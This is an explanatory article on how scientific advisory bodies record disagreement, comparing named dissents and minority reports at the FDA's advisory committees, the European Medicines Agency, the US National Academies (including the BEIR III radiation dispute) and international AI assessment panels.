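# Minority reports and named dissent in scientific advisory assessments

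## What counts as a minority report or a named dissent?

Governments regularly ask panels of experts what the science shows on a question they have to decide, such as whether to approve a drug. Panel members often disagree, and panels vary widely in how much of that disagreement they publish. A minority report is a reasoned statement by members who reject all or part of their committee's findings, and it may appear with the main report or separately. A named dissent is a broader category that includes any published record linking an identified person to disagreement with an assessment.

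The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim assessment to which 75 experts contributed, came out in May 2024. It has a page headed "Differing views", which names only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel. Seoighe thought the report's tone was excessively negative and asked for future editions to cover more of AI's effects on society. By the definitions above, this is a named dissent but hardly a minority report, because Seoighe objected to the tone and coverage rather than to any particular finding.

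An advisory body can disclose that its members disagree, how many dissent, what their reasons are, and who they are. Most of these can be disclosed without the others. For example, a report can record a vote of "nine in favour, four against" without giving reasons, or print the minority's argument in an unsigned appendix without saying how many members agree with it.

In *Minority Reports*, the philosopher Haixin Dang (2023) takes the US Supreme Court as a model for scientific groups because its justices publish dissenting opinions next to the majority opinion. Justices also write concurring opinions, in which they accept the ruling but for different legal reasons. A vote count doesn't show this difference because it includes concurring justices in the majority. Similarly, two members of a scientific committee might both conclude that a chemical causes cancer, one from experiments on rats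 and the other from the medical records of factory workers. If the rat experiments turn out to be faulty, only the first member has a reason to reconsider, and a reader who saw only the vote count would not know that.

### The forms, roughly in order of disclosure

1. Unattributed description. The authors write that experts disagree and leave it there. Example: "There is no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are", from the conclusion of the 2024 interim AI report.
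2. Calibrated language. The authors attach a fixed phrase to a finding, and the phrase stands for a stated level of evidence, agreement or probability. Example: "medium confidence" in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.
3. Anonymous tally. The body publishes how many members took each position and withholds their names. Example: the US Federal Reserve's chart of interest-rate forecasts, in which each policymaker is one unlabelled dot.
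4. Recorded vote. The body publishes each member's name and choice. Example: the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, which put names and votes on the public record under the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008).
5. Attributed footnote. The body prints a short objection in a footnote or appendix, under the objector's name. Example: Seoighe's entry, which belongs to a type that the rest of these pages call a differing-view note.
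6. Signed minority report. The dissenters set out their own reading of the evidence at length and sign it. Example: the political scientist James Q. Wilson's dissent from a 2004 review of research on guns and violence, which the US National Research Council printed as an appendix.
7. Resignation or public letter. The dissenter leaves, or goes to the public directly. Example: the hurricane researcher Chris Landsea, who withdrew from the IPCC's fourth assessment in 2005 and explained why in an open letter.

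The order is only rough because the forms disclose different kinds of information, not just different amounts. A recorded vote names every member but may give no reasons. An attributed footnote gives a name and a reason but no count. One panel member had views noted in 2024, but the text doesn't show how many others shared them and kept quiet. With a resignation or a public letter, the dissenter discloses the disagreement, and the body itself may disclose nothing. Dang points out that a co-author of a scientific paper who rejects the majority's results can usually do no more than take her name off the paper or leave the collaboration.

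Bodies can also combine these forms. FDA advisers may give reasons for their recorded votes after voting ends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed both notes of dissenting opinions and a vote on the final report, while governments were still negotiating the panel's design. The council in charge would aim for consensus and, failing that, decide by a two-thirds majority.

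A recorded vote against the majority, an attributed footnote, a signed minority report and a public letter are all named dissents. An agreed text that offers only unattributed description or calibrated language is an unattributed consensus. It may describe the disagreement in detail, but readers cannot tell from it who holds which view. A minority report can also be unsigned, in which case it is not a named dissent. A resignation letter is harder to classify. It serves the same purpose as a minority report if it explains which findings the writer considers wrong and why, but by then the writer is no longer a member of the committee.

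### Panel members and outside experts

An expert assessment can report disagreement from members of the panel that makes it or from outside experts who have published their views elsewhere.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the interim AI report that treat disagreement in the wider expert community separately from dissent by panel members. Writers should acknowledge where and why the wider community disagrees. Panel members see a near-final draft, and if they still disagree with it, they may have their own views noted in the published version.

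The interim report's pages on fairness show how an outsider's disagreement usually appears in print. The report describes how hard it is to make an AI system fair by every measure without giving up something else, such as accuracy. It then gives a counter-argument from researchers who think the definitions of fairness can largely be reconciled in practice. These researchers are cited by reference number, so a reader has to look up their names. They need not have seen the draft, and they did not choose the words that summarize their position. They were writing about fairness in AI systems before the report existed, so they were not responding to it. A panel member who dissents has read the text and had a chance to change it, and the dissent covers the disagreements that remain.

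Disagreement is also easier to count on a panel than among researchers generally. A panel has a membership list, so "two of thirty members disagree" gives a meaningful fraction of the panel. A body that wanted a denominator for "some researchers disagree" would have to run a survey.

Someone outside the advisory body can still be a named dissenter. If the body prints that a particular professor rejects its finding, the professor counts because the statement links an identified person to disagreement with the assessment, even though the body wrote it and the professor may not know about it. An outsider who reads the finished report and publishes a rebuttal in a public letter is also a named dissenter.

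### Believing a text and letting it stand

Suppose a chair asks ten panel members for the chance of a serious accident in the next decade, and their private answers range from 1% to 30%. All ten could honestly sign a sentence calling the risk real and hard to estimate, even though their estimates differ thirtyfold. Or suppose one member thinks a paragraph in chapter four is wrong but lets it through because she judges it too minor to dispute. Her name still appears on the cover with everyone else's.

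In both cases the members have agreed to let a text stand, which they can do without agreeing that every statement in it is true. Some bodies say explicitly which kind of agreement they mean. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* opens with a notice that it represents a "majority consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's newer and permanent panel, attached much the same notice to its *Preliminary Report*, including the word "unilateral".

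Dang notes that many scientific journals have authorship guidelines that require each author to endorse every part of a paper. Putting one's name on such a paper is therefore, at least officially, a statement of belief. A member's name on a UN report indicates only broad agreement, so a member who did not dissent may still disagree with particular sentences.

A member who signs a dissent may still accept most of the report, so it is worth checking exactly what the dissent rejects before treating the member as an opponent of the whole report.

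### Perceived authority and eminence

Perceived authority is how far readers believe an assessment and think it should guide decisions. It can be much higher or lower than the quality of the assessment warrants. For example, readers may dismiss a sound assessment because they don't trust the people who wrote it.

Eminence here means standing among one's peers, usually shown by prizes, citations and high office. The UN panel's members elected two eminent co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, is a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Neither prize measures how often its holder has been right about the risks of AI. Eminent people may well be more accurate on a given question, but that would need to be checked, and the term does not assume it.

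Having a seat on a panel is different from being an eminent researcher. Countries nominated the members of the advisory panel for the interim AI report, and they did not all send AI researchers. Seoighe, deputy chief executive of the funding agency Research Ireland, described the role as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, as Silicon Republic reported in *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025). For the UN panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) called for outstanding expertise but also geographical and gender balance, with no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied for 40 places. Under such rules, many eminent researchers will be outside any given panel, so a dissent by a panel member may or may not also be a disagreement by an eminent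 researcher.

### Five bodies compared

The table sets out the formal position at five bodies, two of which have been mentioned only in passing. The US National Academies are private institutions that assemble expert committees to advise the government. The National Research Council, which printed Wilson's dissent, was their working arm. The International AI Safety Report is the series that began with the 2024 interim report.

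| Body | Who decides | Are votes published? | May a dissenter sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committees | The committee advises and the FDA decides | Yes, with names | Members may explain their votes; the 2008 guidance has no rule on written dissents |
| US National Academies | The study committee agrees on a text, which the Academies review before release | No | Yes, in a statement printed with the report |
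| IPCC | Scientists write the chapters; governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | No; approval is by consensus | No; differing scientific views go into the text without names |
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair | No; the procedures provide for no vote | Yes, in a footnote or appendix |
| UN AI panel | The 40 members | The founding resolution has no rule on voting | The founding resolution has no rule on dissent |

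The last column is about permission, which members may never use. Dang describes a psychology project, the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions influence emotions. The organisers had deliberately recruited believers and sceptics, and had promised to publish any substantial dissent as a supplement to the paper. Nobody wrote a dissent, because the collaborators dealt with their disagreements in the main text.

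Two of the rows may soon be out of date. The procedures behind the International AI Safety Report entry covered only the first two editions, and the UK government wanted them reviewed before any more came out. The UN panel's members have the last word because their findings need no approval from the UN, but it is unclear how they will settle disagreements among themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel. They adopted a vague resolution instead, which left open even how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

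## How do medicines regulators record how each adviser voted?

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. When the evidence is hard to interpret or the drug is controversial, the FDA can put questions to one of its advisory committees. Any votes go on the public record with the members' names, so anyone can look up which advisers disagreed with the majority and what they said.

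### A committee meeting, step by step

In July 2026 an FDA panel considered deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting condition. The manufacturer, Capricor, had reported a successful late-stage trial, but FDA scientists were sceptical of its data. The panel voted 9–3 that the results were not "substantial evidence" that the therapy works (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

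*Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the usual course of an FDA advisory committee meeting, which takes a whole day. FDA staff and the company each present their analysis of the data, and members of the public can speak if they register. The committee then discusses two to six questions that the FDA wrote beforehand. A standard drug committee has 11 members, who serve for four years. Because some members are absent and the FDA invites guest specialists, the number of voters usually varies between 6 and 18.

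In its 2008 guidance, the FDA recommends this procedure for the vote:

1. The chair draws out everyone's views before the vote, including those of members who can't vote, and answers questions about what the wording means.
2. All voting members answer at the same moment, with a yes, a no or an abstention.
3. Nobody discusses the question while the vote is under way.
4. Someone reads out each member's name and vote for the public record.
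5. Members may then explain their votes.

About a month later the FDA puts a full transcript on its website, typically 300 to 500 pages long.

Almost every member explains their vote. In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read the transcripts of the FDA's cancer drug committee from 2008 to 2022 and found explanations for 990 of 1,021 votes. One member said, "It was 51-49 in my head". That vote counts the same in the tally as one cast without doubt.

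The three members who sided with Capricor are named dissenters, but they produced no minority report, because members explain their votes aloud, one by one. A reader has to piece together the minority's case from the transcript.

Some meetings end without a vote. For example, the FDA typically doesn't ask for one when it wants advice on how to design a clinical trial.

### From voting in turn to voting at once

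Until July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted one after another, each stating their name and vote. Since then they have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and from 2009 by machine. The FDA published the new procedure as a draft in 2007 and adopted it in 2008.

The FDA's main worry was that early votes might influence later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing. Suppose the first seven of twelve members have voted yes, and the eighth was leaning towards no. She may decide that the others saw something she missed, or she may not want to spoil a unanimous result in front of patients who want the drug. If she votes yes for either reason, the FDA doesn't learn how she read the evidence herself. Researchers have since used FDA votes to test whether members herded, meaning that they voted with earlier voters against their own reading of the evidence.

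The FDA was also concerned that remarks during the vote could change the question. If the first member says "yes, provided the label warns about liver damage", the next might answer that amended question while a third answers the original, so the final count would combine answers to different questions.

Urfalino and Costa think this part of the reform deserved more attention than it got. Members who voted aloud could qualify a yes as they gave it. Now they vote silently and can qualify their votes only afterwards, when it no longer affects what a yes means in the count. The reform made the tally easier to interpret, but it also made the explanations more important because they now contain all the nuance.

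Urfalino and Costa report that critics already suspected committee members of conformism, partly because so many votes were unanimous or nearly so. Of 38 votes the researchers collected, 17 were unanimous. Unanimity alone is weak evidence of conformism, because members also agree when the data are clear.

A secret ballot would also have kept early voters from influencing later ones, and it would have made it harder for a drug company to reward a helpful adviser, since the company couldn't know how anyone had voted. In the guidance, the FDA rejected secret ballots on the grounds that each expert's opinion "should be clearly understood and identified with that expert". According to Urfalino and Costa, even the agency's critics had never proposed them.

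They suggest that fear of collusion between experts and companies helps to explain this. In February 2005 a committee voted narrowly in favour of two controversial painkillers, Vioxx and Bextra. A study of the members' finances commissioned by the *New York Times* found that 10 of the 32 had ties to drug companies. Because the votes were public, readers could check how those ten had voted. If the ballot had been secret, they could not have told whether the votes were correlated with the ties, and could have suspected the whole committee.

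### How often does the FDA follow the vote?

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021, apart from two on controlled substances. At 219 of those meetings, members voted on whether the FDA should approve a new drug. The researchers compared each result with what the FDA had done within a year of the vote and by 30 November 2022. They left out four tied votes.

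| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had acted in line after one year | FDA had acted in line by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because committees voted twice on eight drugs, and Daval and colleagues dropped the first vote. For six of those drugs, the committee switched from no to yes. The FDA later approved all eight.

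After a rejection, a company can run another trial and apply again, so more of the drugs reach the market over time, however the committee voted. This raises the FDA's agreement with yes votes and lowers its agreement with no votes, so the 67% agreement with no votes doesn't mean that the FDA overrules one in three of them. Among approved drugs, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. In many of the slow cases, the FDA may well have had evidence that the committee never saw, and it usually didn't reconvene the committee to review it.

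Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its advisers depends on the date of the comparison. One year after the vote, it had not approved 22 drugs that committees favoured and had approved 8 that they opposed. By November 2022, the numbers were 5 and 20, respectively.

Across all the types of decision the researchers compared, including new uses for existing drugs and safety warnings, the FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. The votes may not have changed the FDA's mind. Daval and colleagues point out that committee members may be good at predicting what the agency was already going to do, or that the agency may organise committees to favour the answer it wants.

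The study also reveals little about how the FDA treats dissenters, because the researchers recorded only which side won. In 2018, for instance, a committee backed the drug volanesorsen by 12 votes to 8, and the FDA had not approved it by late 2022. The statistics count that vote the same as a unanimous one. They can't show whether officials take more notice of a large minority than a small one, or whether it matters to them who dissented.

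### The aducanumab decision

In 2020 an FDA advisory committee voted almost unanimously against aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The FDA still approved it in 2021, using accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on preliminary signs of benefit while it runs further trials.

The vote was so lopsided that the FDA could hardly say its advisers had been divided. Daval and colleagues cite the case as an example of how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling its advisers without properly justifying the decision. For most meetings, FDA staff and the company prepare a "point-counterpoint" document that sets out the reasons for approving or rejecting the drug. Kate Rawson, who moderated a conference panel on the committees in February 2024, said that aducanumab was the only case in which the FDA hadn't used one. She called this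 a missed opportunity for the agency to explain itself (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*).

Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug so it could concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, instead attributes the decision to concerns about safety and effectiveness (Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*). If Biogen's explanation is correct, the withdrawal was a business decision and doesn't show whether the committee was right about the evidence.

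### The dispute over "gladiator votes"

According to Eglovitch, the aducanumab decision prompted the FDA to consider reforming its committees. Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner at the time, wanted them to spend more time on discussion and less on voting. He told an industry meeting in February 2023 that their purpose was "not to produce gladiator votes" that people could use to say the FDA disagreed with its advisers. He thought full-time civil servants should decide whether to approve a drug, and that a committee could give more useful advice on other questions. He made a similar point at a Senate hearing in May 2024.

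Califf reasonably worried about how people read the votes. A committee member answers a question about the data, sometimes with serious reservations, and the news reports the vote as a win or a loss for the company. If the FDA then decides differently, it has to explain why it "went against" a committee that only advises it.

Some of his senior officials disagreed with him in public. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, argued that a vote makes members give reasons, because "if you say no, you have to explain why it's no". Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, said that drug companies tend to hear what they want to hear in meetings with the agency's reviewers, and that a vote is harder to misunderstand.

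Public Citizen, whose staff often testify at committee meetings, also opposed the change. In its newsletter article *FDA Advisory Committees* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2024), the group argued that without a vote, the FDA or the company could more easily put its own spin on the discussion. A vote also makes the FDA more likely to explain itself when it decides the other way. This second benefit comes from the tally, so it would remain even if the FDA withheld the members' names.

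Stein's argument is less decisive than it sounds. Greenberg and colleagues did find that nearly all members of the cancer committee explained their votes, but a chair could ask everyone for their reasons without holding a vote. The advantage of a vote is that everyone has to answer the same question. If members only discuss a drug, each can focus on the aspect that interests them, and a reader may not be able to tell whether most of them thought it worked.

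The FDA held a high-profile committee meeting on opioids without a vote. *No Vote, No Mandate?*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, presented the meeting as an example of the difficulties with Califf's approach.

Committee members mostly want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* draws on 2024 interviews with 30 current and former members, 87% of whom gave voting the highest score for importance. The sample is small, and advisers may value voting because it is the part of the process that gives them the most influence.

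Greenberg and colleagues more directly tested the objection that yes-or-no votes force members into answers that don't fit their views. If that were so, many members should have complained about the format when they explained their votes. The researchers found some sign of struggle or reluctance in 92 of the 990 explanations, or 9.3%. The most common reasons were doubts about analyses the company had run after the trial ended, and patients' need for a treatment when few others existed. Only seven members blamed the wording of the question. One of them believed that the drug worked and that the FDA should approve it, but hated having to vote on whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

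The wording of the question made a difference overall. Members had trouble with about 4% of votes on whether the FDA should approve a drug. The rate was roughly 5 percentage points higher for votes on the balance of benefits and risks, and 15 points higher for votes on withdrawing or keeping an approved use.

Greenberg and colleagues concluded that difficulty with voting is not, by itself, a reason to abandon yes-or-no questions. Their method probably misses some doubts, because members were speaking in public and may have wanted to sound sure. Still, the result suggests that most members can give a yes or no they are willing to defend. It also shows why the FDA publishes the explanations with the votes, since a reader with only the tally can't pick out the 9%.

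### Fewer votes in 2025, and a partial return in 2026

*As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the FDA's advisory committees met 14 times in 2025, the first year of the second Trump administration, compared with 38 times in 2024. Officials told Lawrence that the meetings were slow and expensive, and one said that the experts "do not do their homework". The FDA began consulting the committees on a smaller share of new drugs much earlier. Abrams cites a study which found that it consulted them on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 6% of those it approved in 2021.

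In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of committee meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed". He preferred to ask committees general questions, such as how to measure whether any Duchenne drug works, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

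The FDA also went against its advisers more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies counted three disagreements in seven cases that year, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, since one fewer disagreement would have lowered the rate to 29%.

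Meanwhile, Commissioner Marty Makary's FDA began holding what it called expert panels. It had held six by February 2026, on subjects such as food allergies and testosterone treatment. The speakers give short individual presentations and don't vote. The FDA doesn't screen them for conflicts of interest, according to the lawyer Joseph Daval and the physician Aaron Kesselheim, two of the researchers behind the 2023 study of committee votes. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises their case against the panels.

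The first panel they discuss met in July 2025 to talk about hormone therapy for menopause. In November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove prominent safety warnings from the products, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. There is no vote tally to check his claim against. The speakers' individual opinions were public, but the FDA had never asked them all the same question about the warnings. The panel also didn't reach a conclusion that any of them could dissent from.

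Daval and Kesselheim think the panels are probably unlawful. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and publish their documents. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Act covers a group only if the government seeks advice from the group as a whole, rather than from its members individually. The FDA describes its panellists as individuals who may offer their own recommendations, which Daval and Kesselheim see as an attempt to exploit that ruling. Genevieve Kanter, a public policy researcher not involved in their article, agreed that the panels are likely unlawful but doubted that anyone has enough to gain from suing.

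Committee votes became more common again in 2026. In June, members unanimously supported a flu vaccine from Moderna (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, a committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The vote on Capricor's therapy came six days later. The FDA had cancelled an earlier committee meeting on that therapy in 2025 and then rejected the therapy without a vote. In September, advisers backed a blood test for many cancers at once (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing*).

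On 30 September the FDA (2026) started a national search for new voting members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work. It is hard to say how long this will last. Makary resigned earlier in the year, and Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the agency got another acting commissioner, Brenner, at the end of November.

The choice of members may matter as much as the number of meetings. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a job that career staff used to handle. If political appointees chose only experts who agreed with them, the record would contain very little dissent even if the FDA still published every name and vote.

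### Signed dissents in Europe

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, publishes disagreement within its committee for human medicines. The committee meets in private, and the European Commission makes the final decision on whether a company may sell a medicine. EU Regulation 726/2004 requires the committee to try to reach a scientific consensus. If it can't, its opinion must include the majority's position and any "divergent positions", with the grounds for each.

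European members who disagree sign a divergent position, which the agency attaches to the published assessment of the drug. This short minority report is much easier to find than a dissenter's remarks in a 400-page FDA transcript. But members of the European majority don't each give their own reasons, whereas an FDA transcript can show that two members voted yes for quite different reasons, or that one of them nearly voted no.

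## How do science academies and expert committees publish dissents?

The US National Academies, like the European Medicines Agency, have their committees deliberate in private and publish any signed dissents with the agreed text. Dissents on radiation, scientific misconduct and car safety show that readers can learn a lot from a dissent, but that its usefulness to them depends heavily on whether anyone answers it.

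### How the Academies write a report

A National Academies study usually starts with a federal agency's question. According to the *NRC Report Development Procedures*, a set of guides for committee members and reviewers from around 2005, the agency and the Academies' staff first agree on a written statement of task. The Academies then choose 10 to 20 unpaid experts, check them for conflicts of interest and try to balance their points of view. The committee usually hears evidence in public but meets in private to work out its conclusions. Afterwards the Academies post a short notice of who attended and which topics came up, without revealing anyone's views.

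Once the committee is satisfied with a draft, it sends the draft to anonymous outside experts. The committee must answer the reviewers' comments in writing but needn't agree with them. One or two independent monitors check the answers. The agency that paid for the study can't ask for changes.

Under the National Academies' current published principles, drafts and reviewers' comments stay confidential even after a report is published. An Academies committee leaves little record besides its report, whereas an FDA committee leaves a transcript of several hundred pages. If an Academies report doesn't mention a disagreement among committee members, outsiders have almost no way to find out about it.

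Under the guides, members were to aim for consensus, but not by weakening their conclusions so much that the report no longer helped anyone understand the issue. Each member had the right to dissent, under terms set out in the brochure for reviewers. Dissent was a last resort. A dissent could run to 5,000 words and went in an appendix, which had to be mentioned in both the introduction and the table of contents. The dissenter had to stay within the statement of task and couldn't misrepresent the majority. Reviewers commented on the dissent too, but its author didn't have to respond formally, whereas the committee had to do so for the main text.

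The National Academies still stated on their website in 2016 that every member could issue a dissenting opinion. Their current *Guidelines for the Review of Products* require all the authors to approve the final draft and don't mention dissents, so some of these rules, including the 5,000-word limit, may have changed.

The guides describe printed dissents as rare but give no count. The Academies were then publishing 200 to 300 reports a year, so even if ten a year had included a dissent, at least 95% would have been unanimous. Members are unpaid, and one who objects to a paragraph can often get it reworded, which is much less work than writing an appendix at the end of the study.

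### A radiation report with dissents on both sides

In 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the Academies to update their estimates of how much low doses of radiation harm people. The result was the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), usually known as BEIR III after the committee's initials. Two committee members refused to endorse it. One thought its main estimates of cancer risk were too low, and the other thought they were too high.

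The committee had fairly good data on high doses, mostly from atomic bomb survivors and patients treated with radiation. It had very little data on low doses, which matter for most workers and patients. To estimate the risk at low doses, the members had to assume a curve relating dose to risk. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that curve, using an invented population in which a dose of 100 rads (an old unit of radiation dose) causes 100 extra cancers. In the middle row, the two terms contribute equally at 100 rads.

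| Curve | Extra cancers at dose D | At 100 rads | At 10 rads | Who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | aD | 100 | 10 | Edward Radford, for every cancer except leukaemia |
| Linear-quadratic | aD + bD² | 100 | 5.5 | Most of the committee |
| Quadratic | bD² | 100 | 1 | Harald Rossi |

All three curves fit the high-dose figure perfectly, but they differ tenfold at 10 rads, about what a person receives from natural sources in a century. The committee acknowledged that its low-dose estimates depended more on the assumed curve than on the data.

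Radford, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, chaired the committee. At a press conference in May 1979, he presented a version of the report that used the linear curve for most cancers. Rossi, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, then presented a minority report, and Radford publicly challenged him to a debate. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, was listening at the back of the hall. He told Knudson (1980), a reporter for the *Baltimore Sun*, that he was "aghast" because the two men had already had two years to settle the matter in the committee room.

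Handler stopped the report's distribution and appointed seven members, but not Radford or Rossi, to rewrite the cancer sections. By August 1979, he said, Rossi's supposed minority view was "really the majority view, if you count noses".

The new group chose the linear-quadratic curve, and the committee used it to estimate that a single dose of 10 rads would raise cancer deaths 0.5% to 1.4% above their natural level. This was about half the 1979 estimate, according to Knudson. Albert Hilberg, the committee's staff scientist until he retired in 1979, told her that the group could find no middle ground between the linear and quadratic curves, so it added them together. The committee's stated reason was that the combined curve was consistent with both human and laboratory evidence. Both accounts could be true, but only the second appeared in the published report.

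### What Radford and Rossi disagreed about

The Academies printed both dissents at the end of the main cancer chapter, with a notice that nobody had reviewed or edited them. The Academies were therefore stricter with dissenters by 2005 than in 1980.

Part of Radford's complaint was about procedure. The subcommittee on cancer had voted for the linear curve in October 1977 and never reversed the vote. It last met in December 1978. Its members could comment on the rewritten sections only by mail, and few replied.

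The scientific dispute was largely about Nagasaki. Scientists at the time believed that the Hiroshima bomb had exposed people to a substantial dose of neutrons, while the Nagasaki bomb had exposed them almost entirely to gamma rays, which affect the body much as X-rays do. The EPA mainly needed to know about X-rays and gamma rays, so the Nagasaki data seemed more relevant. Death certificates from Nagasaki showed few extra cancers except at high doses.

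Rossi accepted this at face value. He detected no excess cancers in Nagasaki below about 300 rads, and argued that neutrons had caused the additional cancers in Hiroshima. This fitted a theory he had helped to develop, in which radiation does lasting harm to a cell when two small injuries occur close together. At low doses such pairs are rare, so the risk falls faster than the dose.

Radford thought the death certificates were a poor record of who had cancer. Many women with breast cancer lived for years and died of something else, thyroid cancer was rarely fatal, and autopsies had shown that doctors misdiagnosed more than half of lung cancers. The tumour registries, which recorded diagnoses, showed much better agreement between Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also argued that the apparent difference between the cities came mainly from one high-dose group, with too few Nagasaki survivors to give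 a reliable rate.

Rossi thought the committee's estimates of radiation risk were too high, but he also thought it had underestimated the danger of neutrons. If the Academies had published only his name and the words "considers the estimates too high", readers would have missed his concern about neutrons.

The majority printed no separate reply, but Radford answered Rossi in his own dissent. Rossi had included a graph of cancer deaths in the two cities without adjusting for age, saying the adjustment would make little difference. Radford objected that the adjustment was a major one, because cancer becomes much more common with age and the Nagasaki group was younger.

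A third statement came from Edward Webster, a physicist at Massachusetts General Hospital, with the support of two other members. The Academies said it was not a dissent. Like a judge who writes a concurring opinion, Webster accepted the linear-quadratic curve, but he objected to an adjustment that had multiplied the linear part of the estimate for solid tumours by 3.5. He wrote that without it, the committee's preferred estimates would have been about a third as large.

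Webster's comments make the majority's position look less like a sensible middle ground between the two dissents. At least three members who accepted the middle curve doubted the numbers the committee had obtained from it and thought the evidence pointed to lower ones.

In his covering letter to the EPA, Handler defended the delay as necessary to avoid "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists". He suggested that the agency use the linear estimates if it wanted to be cautious, and the linear-quadratic ones if it wanted the scientists' best judgment. Radford was still unhappy, and told Knudson that working "behind closed doors like a club is wrong" and that he would never serve on another Academies committee.

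Later evidence mostly favoured Radford. In 1986 scientists revised the estimated radiation doses in both cities and concluded that people in Hiroshima had received far fewer neutrons than previously thought, which removed much of the basis for Rossi's comparison. The Academies' later reviews, BEIR V in 1990 and BEIR VII in 2006, used a linear curve for solid tumours and a linear-quadratic curve for leukaemia, the combination Radford had wanted. BEIR VII also divided its low-dose estimates for solid tumours by 1.5, a modest correction for the possibility that a straight line exaggerates the risk. Radford had allowed for an error of up to a factor of two.

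This is no reason to trust dissenters in general. Radford and Rossi contradicted each other, so they couldn't both have been right.

### A dispute about what to call misconduct

The dissent in *Responsible Science*, the Academies' 1992 report on research integrity, is much shorter, and no experiment could have settled most of it. Howard Schachman and Keith Yamamoto, both biologists at the University of California, signed the National Academy of Sciences' *Minority Statement* (1992) on 30 December 1991 and gave three reasons for not supporting the report.

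The dissenters disliked the report's tone, which they thought gave too little weight to intellectual freedom and trust. They also thought the report defined misconduct too loosely, because its category of "other misconduct" blurred the line between misconduct and merely questionable practices. That line mattered to them because they wanted formal hearings, government oversight and strong sanctions for misconduct, but no government involvement in matters such as sloppy work or authorship disputes. They wanted the report to say more about conflicts of interest and how universities should respond to accusations. They also thought it was too mild about a federal system that listed scientists under investigation before anyone had found them guilty.

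The statement fills about a page and a half between the bibliography and the appendices, and no reply follows it. A reader can see what Schachman and Yamamoto wanted, but can't tell from the statement whether the other members had considered a narrower definition and rejected it, or why.

In 2000 the federal government adopted a common definition of research misconduct, limited to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. This is close to the clear boundary the two dissenters had asked for. The decision shows that policymakers came to prefer a narrow definition, but it doesn't show that either side had made a mistake.

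### Do lighter cars cost lives?

In 2002 the National Academies published a study of the federal fuel economy standards for cars. Manufacturers had originally met the standards partly by making cars smaller and lighter. The committee's majority estimated in one chapter, *Impact of a More Fuel-Efficient Fleet*, that 1,300 to 2,600 fewer people would have died in crashes in 1993 if vehicles had been as large and heavy as in the mid-1970s.

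Two of the committee's 13 members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, rejected the majority's conclusions on safety as "overly simplistic and at least partially incorrect". The National Academies printed their dissent as Appendix A.

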